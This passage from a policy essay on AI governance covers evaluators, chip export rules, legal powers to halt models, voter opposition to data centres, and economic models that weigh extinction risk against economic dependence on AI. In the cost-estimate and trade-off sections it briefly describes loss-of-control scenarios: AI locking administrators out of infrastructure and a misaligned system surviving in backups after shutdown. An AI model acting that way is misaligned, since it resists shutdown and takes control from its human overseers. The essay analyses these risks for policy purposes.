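### Can the industry police itself?

Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his business. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale.

Karpf objects most strongly to comparing embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks. The government requires banks to accept supervisors and fines them heavily for ignoring them, whereas Anthropic's evaluators are there at the company's invitation. Karpf also asks who will pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he argues that an evaluator who does similar work beside those employees for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply to join them. If the industry's own funders match the salary, she has a reason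 to keep those funders happy instead. Karpf expects something like the relationship between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accountants who approved its books before it collapsed.

He is right about the current arrangement. Anthropic chooses the evaluators and writes their contract, as Vonk also points out. But outsiders with limited powers can still be useful. The public learned a great deal about the Hugging Face attack from METR's short investigation at OpenAI.

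The objection is weaker against the plan as a whole, because Amodei wants governments to require evaluators. By November he also called for mandatory tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with the power to block a model's internal training as well as its release. He wanted states to be free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and he said obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued.

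Anthropic had circulated a much weaker draft bill in Congress only weeks earlier. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) describes a draft under which evaluators would need no licence. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the bill would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it. Karpf's warning that companies will shape the rules to suit themselves applies more to drafts like this one than to Amodei's essays.

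### China and the problem of checking

Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. Slowing down to gain the extra year or two he hopes for would therefore use up their entire lead, unless China also slowed down or the United States found a way to hold it back.

Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra told a Senate committee in December 2025 that access to advanced chips, and the tools to make them, was the most important controllable factor in whether China could catch up (Chhabra, 2025). Anthropic also argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power. Chinese developers had got around the export rules by renting chips in data centres abroad. Since 19 November, the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS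 Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access completely.

That longer lead would give American companies more room to slow down, but the chip rules don't require them to. The rules may also make an agreement harder to reach. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says that many American policymakers treat AI as a contest that only one country can win. Chinese officials who have heard this view may suspect that any proposal to slow down for safety is another way to keep China behind.

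Whether the United States needs China's agreement to slow down depends on how long alignment will take. If a year of work would be enough, the current American lead, combined with tighter chip rules, might be just long enough. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development, thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, longer than any plausible lead. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

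Any agreement would need inspections that work between rivals. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* recommends borrowing from arms control, where countries that distrusted each other still counted each other's missiles. Inspectors could count chips in a similar way, and large data centres are hard to hide. Inspectors would find it much harder to see what a company does with a model it already has. For example, an engineer could break a 60-day waiting period by asking the new model to improve some training code. An evaluator inside the building might notice, but China and the United States would both have to let foreigners into their laboratories. So far, the two governments have only taken steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents.

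### Who can order a halt?

Someone also has to be able to stop a model that is already causing harm. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) finds that the law seldom establishes who that is. Oren Perez, a law professor, examined 40 laws and other instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping AI, and none fully explains how to coordinate a halt or when the system may restart.

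Congress has given no American agency a general power to stop an AI system. An executive order that Trump signed in June expressly does not authorise compulsory licences for new models. A week later the government used export controls in an order against Anthropic, but it never published the order or stated its legal basis. That month OpenAI also delayed its GPT 5.6 model at the government's request. It did so under protest, although its agreement with the government was voluntary.

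So the government got its way twice without a law designed for the purpose. Axios, which Perez cites, reported that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down. This is good evidence that an American president can halt a model quickly when the company cooperates. A company that refused might persuade a judge that the government lacked this power, and the model could keep running during the court case.

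Legal authority may not be enough to stop AI agents, which can spread their work across many machines. Perez had two language models from different laboratories classify reports of AI harm. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. When a system could in principle have been stopped but wasn't, the usual obstacle in cases of economic and social harm was that nobody had the authority to order a stop. For agents, it was usually the lack of a technical means to stop them. These explanations rely on guesses about what people could have done, so they are less certain than the 80% figure. Perez wants the law to require a working way to stop an agent at every point where someone could halt it. He also wants emergency powers over the infrastructure agents run on.

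Several proposals would fill part of the gap. According to *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had a bipartisan draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. A member of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also from June, Amodei proposed that the government should be able to block unsafe models much as it can ground unsafe aircraft. This power would cover risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make any of these worse. Perez found in October that Congress still had not created a power to halt AI, and at the end of November Amodei was still outlining what a law should contain.

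### Would voters support a slowdown?

The columnist Martin Wolf argues in The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026) that slowing innovation is the right decision, though it will be hard practically and politically. He is right about much of the practical difficulty, but the politics may be easier than they look, at least in the United States.

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres. They sided against the data centres in nearly every one, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. The results are evidence that some voters would give up AI investment.

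But a town can block a data centre only within its own borders. The developer can then try the next county, and the company that wanted the computing power may wait a few months longer or pay a little more. Slowing the build-out noticeably would take many more such votes, or statewide limits, and the frontier companies might respond by giving their research a larger share of the computing power they already have.

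Most of these voters may not have been thinking about misaligned AI either. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. Amodei thinks hostility to data centres is largely an outlet for wider economic anxieties about AI, and that AI companies should cover any rise in electricity prices. If they did, and also used less water, some of the opposition would probably fade, but this would not make their models safer.

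## How the two risks compare when probability and harm are weighed

Slowing AI would cost money soon but reduce the chance of disaster later. To judge whether that is worthwhile, a government needs a way to compare a slump with a catastrophe. The usual way is to estimate the expected loss from each in dollars, which requires putting a dollar value on the risk of death.

Economists estimate the price of preventing a death from what people give up to avoid small risks. If 10,000 workers would each accept $1,420 less a year for a job with a 1-in-10,000 lower risk of death, together they would give up $14.2 million to prevent one death. Economists call this total the value of a statistical life, which is not the amount a person would accept to die. The US Department of Transportation currently uses $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million for 2012, according to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation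 of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, since updated).

### A worked comparison

At that price, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $142,000 to the average American. That is more than a year and a half of American output per head, which was about $90,000 in 2025. A slump that cost 5% of one year's output would cost $4,500 a person, and

$4,500 / $14,200,000 ≈ 0.032%.

By this measure, the slump is about as bad as a one-in-3,200 chance that everyone dies. If a life is valued at $10 million, a figure many economists use, the equivalent risk is about one in 2,200.

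The slump may never happen either. In the earlier example, which uses invented numbers, the official estimates a 30% chance of a slump and a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity.

| | Slump | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 30% | 1% |
| Loss per person if it happens | $4,500 | $1.42 million (a 10% chance of death) |
| Expected loss per person | $1,350 | $14,200 |

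The catastrophe's expected loss is about ten times the slump's. The two would be equal only if the catastrophe's probability were about 0.1%. A loss of 5% of output is also a pessimistic figure for a slump, several times what Furman's simulation suggests for an orderly end to the build-out.

But this result assumes that the slump ends. Suppose the country instead lost 5% of its output, or $4,500 a person, every year from then on, perhaps because people had lost skills they could not recover. If money a year from now counts for 3% less than money today, the total loss is $4,500 / 0.03, or $150,000 a person. At a probability of 30%, the expected loss is $45,000, three times the expected loss from the catastrophe. Someone who expects dependence to do permanent damage can therefore consider it the bigger risk while accepting the same value of a life and the same chance of a catastrophe.

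### What the comparison leaves out

A large expected loss is a reason to act only if people can reduce it. In the example, hospital drills and other preparations that halved the cost of the slump would be worth $675 a person. Safety research would be worth as much if it removed about 5% of the risk of catastrophe. The official also needs to know which of these would cost less to achieve, which the table doesn't show.

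The price of a life is also unreliable for large risks. Hardly anyone who would pay $1,420 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death could pay $1.42 million to avoid a one-in-ten chance. Few people would accept $14.2 million in exchange for certain death. The official's figures avoid the worst of this problem, because a 1% chance of losing a tenth of humanity gives each person a 0.1% chance of dying, which is roughly the risk American loggers face every year. The problem is much more serious for someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 30%.

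The comparison also depends on how heavily future losses are discounted. At 3% a year, a loss 30 years away counts for about two-fifths as much as the same loss today, which favours dealing with a slump that could come at any time. Most people accept discounting for money, since they could invest it in the meantime. It is harder to justify for lives, because a death in 2056 is as bad for the person who dies as a death today.

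The calculation also leaves out people who haven't been born yet. If a tenth of humanity died, the survivors could still have children and rebuild, but extinction would make that impossible. Many people therefore think a 10% chance of extinction is much worse than the certain death of one person in ten, even though both give each individual the same chance of dying.

### How much risk faster growth is worth

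AI may also make people much richer, which the comparison so far leaves out. The Stanford economist Charles Jones has studied how large a risk of extinction that benefit would justify. In the first model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), AI raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, and people can stop using it whenever they like.

The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value, which economists represent with a number, γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so wellbeing can never rise above a certain limit. At a 1% yearly risk of extinction, people should use the AI for 40 years if γ is 1, which would make them 55 times richer at a one-in-three total risk of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a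 half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2%, they should never start, with either value of γ.

This first model assumes no economic growth without AI. The forum post *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds some non-AI growth and finds that this weakens the case for accepting high levels of risk.

In Jones's second model, the economy grows 2% without AI, and extinction is a one-time risk that people take when they adopt AI. The model also allows for AI halving the death rate, from 1% a year to 0.5%, by curing diseases. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth accepting.

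| γ | AI raises growth to 10% | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Medical progress makes such a difference because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra income does. A person who might die of cancer or in an AI catastrophe cares about the total risk of dying, whatever the cause.

The same reasoning gives a rough test of whether a slowdown is worthwhile. In the Anthropic Institute's "substantial" scenario, a year's delay would leave output about 3% lower in 2030. At 2025 incomes, that is $2,700 a person, equivalent to a 0.019% chance of death. If people lost only money, the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.98%. But if AI would also halve the death rate, a year's delay would give everybody another 0.5% chance of dying. The delay would then have to cut the risk of extinction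 from 1% to below 0.5%.

This is a better argument against slowing down than anything Sacks said about the economy. But it assumes that AI would bring enormous medical progress almost at once, and that a slowdown would delay all of it. Researchers could keep using existing models to look for cures while developers held back new ones. Also, most of the people who died during the delay would be old, whereas extinction would kill the young as well.

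Giving more weight to future people can either lower or raise the extinction risk worth accepting. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls, because extinction counts as a greater loss. But if AI also lengthens everyone's life from then on, the acceptable risk can rise, because future people benefit too. In one of Jones's examples, AI brings limitless wealth and halves the death rate. Lowering the discount rate, which gives future people more weight, then raises the acceptable risk from about 30% to about 91%.

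The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) reached a far more cautious result in *The Economics of p(doom)*, whose title uses slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. They compare a world that grows at 1.75% a year with one in which AI takes over the important decisions. If the AI's goals suit people, growth reaches 30% a year, and if they don't, everyone dies immediately. With γ at 1 and a discount rate of 3%, a planner acting for humanity should accept up to a 45% chance of extinction. With γ at 2, the limit is about one in 100,000.

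Jones's limit for the same γ is 4.9%, more than 4,000 times as high. The main reason is that the models differ in how good they assume life already is. Jones values a year of life at six times what an American consumes in a year, to match official figures like the Department of Transportation's. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple, *c*, of the minimum needed to survive. When γ is 2, wellbeing in their model is 1 − 1/*c*. Their results imply that *c* starts at about 47,000, so people already enjoy 99.998% of the greatest possible wellbeing and would be risking all of it for almost no gain from AI.

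Starting with *c* at 7 instead makes a year of life worth six years of consumption, as in Jones's model, and the same equations then give a limit of about 8%. So the one-in-100,000 figure is a poor guide to how cautious a government should be. Both models still support considerable caution when γ is 2 or more and AI brings only wealth, since experts such as Christiano and Hubinger put the risk at around 10%.

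### How much to spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates how much people should pay to make AI safer, assuming its development goes ahead. He uses Covid-19 as a rough benchmark. Americans gave up about 4% of a year's GDP by cutting back on economic activity in response to a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that high.

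In his model, people divide their income between ordinary consumption and safety for a number of years, after which the catastrophe either happens or doesn't. They should keep adding to the safety budget until another dollar would do more good elsewhere. This gives

*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*.

Here *s* is the share of income spent on safety, *δ* is the risk of extinction, and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%. With cautious values of 0.01 for *η*, 1% for *δ* and 180 for *V*, the result is 1.8%, so people should spend a little under 2% of their income on safety.

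The full model gives much larger numbers. Its baseline assumes a 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years, which spending can reduce by at most half. Spending an entire year's GDP would reduce the risk by a quarter. The baseline gives no weight to future generations.

| Change to the baseline | Best yearly spending, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
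| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| The danger comes after 20 years instead of ten | 10.2% |
| A future generation as large as today's population also counts | 29.5% |

Even in the baseline, spending 15.8% of GDP would reduce the risk only from 1% to 0.67%. That share of American GDP was nearly $5 trillion in 2025. There aren't nearly enough safety researchers to spend that much money well, so the figure is more useful as evidence that present spending is too low than as a guide to the right budget.

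Jones also ran the model ten million times with different assumptions, including extinction risks from zero to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs. With his baseline assumptions about what money can achieve, his approximation implies that spending stops being worthwhile once the risk is below about a third of 1%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38% for the whole period to 2100, so their estimate for a single decade would probably be below that threshold. Someone who trusted them might conclude from this model that society should spend nothing on AI safety.

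That conclusion would depend on a guess about how much spending on safety reduces the risk. In the baseline, spending 1% of GDP on safety every year for a decade (more than $3 trillion) removes only about 3% of the risk. If a few hundred well-chosen researchers could achieve that much, paying them would be worthwhile even if the risk were far lower. Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk, although this may matter as much as the probability of a catastrophe.

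Growiec and Prettner estimate that, with γ at 1, people would permanently give up 87.5% of their annual consumption to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. The sacrifice is smaller than it sounds because the economy in that scenario grows by 30% a year, which would make up the loss in about seven years. But a government couldn't ask people to live on an eighth of their income today in the hope that their children will be rich.

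### Disasters short of extinction

Neither Jones nor Growiec and Prettner estimate what it would cost to switch off AI that an economy relies on. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix and colleagues, 2025) contains one such estimate and puts prices on 12 loss-of-control scenarios from other people's work, including these five.

| Scenario | Estimated cost | How they estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems lock administrators out of American infrastructure | $13.3 trillion | Scaled up two hurricanes to the whole country |
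| People shut down an economy that runs on AI | $16.7 trillion | Assumed a fall in output like that of the Great Depression |
| AI helps terrorists release biological weapons | $14.4 trillion | Used the cost of Covid-19 |
| AI releases a far deadlier virus | $120 trillion | Assumed 25% to 35% of people die, at $50,000 a life |
| Human extinction | $543.5 trillion | Averaged the world's total wealth and an estimate at $50,000 a life |

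In the shutdown scenario, automated companies supply one another until people can stop them only by force. Even if the shutdown goes well, it leads to "decades of economic dislocation, deprivation, and possibly famine". The $16.7 trillion estimate is 15% of one year's world output, the same percentage by which output fell between 1929 and 1932. Stix and colleagues call this estimate extremely conservative because the scenario lasts for decades.

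By these figures, extinction costs about 33 times as much as the shutdown, so the shutdown has the larger expected loss if it is more than 33 times as likely. But the ratio depends heavily on the assumptions. At $14.2 million a life, eight billion deaths would cost about 6,800 times as much as the shutdown. That price is too high for the whole world, since most people are much poorer than Americans and could pay less for safety, but $50,000 is far below what American agencies use. If output stayed 15% lower for 20 years, the shutdown would cost $334 trillion before discounting, more than half the cost of extinction in the first comparison.

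The estimates are too rough to rank the two risks, but the scenario is useful because it involves both. People shut the companies down because they have lost control of them, and the shutdown is so expensive because people depend on the companies. An official who listed losses from misalignment and dependence separately and then added them up could easily count this one twice, or leave it out of each list because she assumed it belonged in the other.

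### The value of being able to change course

An ordinary expected-loss calculation assumes people decide once, with the information they have now. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed why this can be a mistake. Once a developer builds on a wild valley, nobody can restore it, but if he waits, he can still build next year, when he may know more about what the valley is worth. So waiting has a value of its own, known as option value.

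Suppose a new AI model would bring $1 billion in benefits if it is safe and do $8 billion of irreversible harm if it isn't, and there is a 10% chance that it isn't. Releasing it today has an expected value of

0.9 × $1 billion − 0.1 × $8 billion = $100 million.

Now suppose that waiting a year would reduce the benefits by 30%, to $700 million, but tests during that year would show whether the model was safe. The company would release it only if it was safe, which has a 90% chance, so the expected value of waiting is 0.9 × $700 million, or $630 million. Waiting is better, even though releasing the model today also looked worthwhile. But if the tests would reveal nothing, waiting would only lose money. Amodei gave a similar reason for not supporting the 2023 pause.

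Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman applied this kind of reasoning to AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). According to Jones's summary, delaying the adoption of a technology with large benefits and harms can be best if the harms are irreversible. Acemoglu and Lensman also found that companies adopt such a technology too quickly when other people bear part of the damage.

People usually apply this argument to misaligned AI, but it applies equally well to dependence. A hospital that replaces its radiologists with AI saves their salaries but gives up the option of going back to them. It would do better to keep them for a few years while it learns how often the software fails, even if it expects to replace them eventually.

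Keeping that option can also make it safe to adopt AI sooner. In the example above, suppose a good fallback let people withdraw a dangerous model after it had done $1 billion of harm instead of $8 billion. Releasing the model today would then be worth $800 million, more than waiting for the tests. Someone who wants the benefits of AI quickly therefore has a reason to pay for fallbacks. A fallback helps only if people notice the danger in time and the model can't stop them from withdrawing it.

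In one of Growiec and Prettner's scenarios, AI runs the whole economy with equipment that people can't operate or understand, and then it stops working. Without a fallback, people might have to return to primitive technology amid widespread violence, which would be a catastrophe even though the AI hadn't attacked anyone.

Delay can also cause irreversible harm. A patient who dies a year before a cure arrives can't benefit from it, and a country that lets a hostile rival build powerful AI first may never catch up. Option value therefore favours whichever choice is easier to reverse, which isn't always waiting and has to be worked out case by case.

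### Should a small and uncertain probability decide the matter?

In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger threatens to kill a trillion people by magic unless you give him $10. If you think he has a one-in-a-billion chance of being able to do it, the expected loss from refusing is 1,000 deaths, yet almost everyone would still refuse. Some critics think arguments about AI extinction work the same way. If a large enough harm outweighs everything else, however weak the evidence, a government that reasons like this could be persuaded to do almost anything.

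Shulman and Thornley accept part of this criticism. Longtermists give great weight to the people who may live in the far future, and one of their well-known arguments implies that humanity should reduce the risk of extinction even if that requires extreme sacrifices from people alive today. Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments can't base policy on that argument. But they argue that governments should still spend much more on preventing catastrophes, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies it.

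The probabilities in this debate are also much higher than one in a billion. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% is nearly four million times as high. And ordinary cost-benefit analysis doesn't always rank catastrophe as the larger risk. In the worked comparison, the slump had the larger expected loss when the chance of catastrophe was below about 0.1%, and in Jones's spending model the best budget can be zero.

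The complaint that the probabilities are poorly grounded is harder to answer. Nobody can show that the chance of an AI takeover is 1% rather than 0.01%, and a calculation that gives an exact answer can hide that uncertainty. But weak evidence is no reason to treat the chance as zero, and the worst predictions about dependence, such as Carvalho's, also rest on weak evidence.

A government can allow for this by checking how much the case for each policy depends on the estimated probability. Giving up several percent of GDP to halt AI might be sensible if the risk were 10% but foolish if it were 0.01%. Outside evaluators cost so little by comparison that they would probably be worthwhile across most of that range, and their findings might narrow it.

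### Do the two worries compete for attention?

Some people who worry about AI's present effects think that talk of extinction distracts from these effects. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms, or emphasised its benefits, and then said how worried they were about different dangers.

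Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. They were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe. So warning the public about misalignment probably doesn't make people worry less about their jobs.

The experiments measured how reading headlines immediately affected people's survey answers. Even if an ordinary person can easily worry about both risks, the two could still compete for a legislature's limited debate time or a regulator's limited staff. The immediate harms in the experiments, such as bias, also differ from economic dependence, which is mostly a future danger.

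### Measures that help with both risks, and measures that trade one for the other

Some precautions reduce both risks, while others reduce one by making the other worse.

| Measure | Effect on dependence | Effect on the risk from misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Tested fallbacks | Work continues when AI fails | Operators can afford to act on a warning |
| Several suppliers | Losing one does less damage | Users can replace a suspect model if the others don't share its fault |
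| Independent evaluation | Buyers learn how often a system fails | Outsiders may find dangerous behaviour before release |
| A sudden end to the data-centre build-out | Share prices and investment fall | Developers may build powerful models more slowly |
| Copies of the same AI in many data centres | Outages become rarer | A misaligned system becomes harder to switch off |
| One closely supervised developer | Everyone relies on a single supplier | Companies have less reason to race |

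The case for fallbacks is the strongest because they are useful even if no AI turns out to be misaligned. Their main drawback is the cost of training and paying people to do work that AI usually does.

Using several suppliers is less clearly good for safety. It gives each AI company more rivals to race against and evaluators more models to check. A bank can reduce these problems by keeping loan officers as its backup instead of paying for another frontier model.

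Independent evaluation helps with economic dependence on AI only if evaluators look for it. The evaluators Anthropic has invited in will study its models and safety practices. They won't find out whether a hospital can read scans without AI, so someone else would have to check that.

As another inexpensive precaution, Stix and colleagues recommend giving an AI system only the access and permissions it needs. An email assistant, for example, doesn't need permission to delete messages if archiving them would keep the inbox just as tidy. Withholding that permission limits what a misaligned assistant could destroy and keeps the records available if people have to take the work back.

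The conflict is greatest when engineers try to make AI more reliable. A hospital wants diagnostic software that keeps running when a data centre fails, so its supplier may install copies in several places and have them restart automatically. If the software turns out to be dangerous, somebody has to find and stop every copy. In one scenario whose cost Stix and colleagues estimated, an AI system meant to protect American infrastructure survives in backups after people take the main systems offline, and recovery is slow. A hospital that relied on trained staff during outages would need fewer copies.
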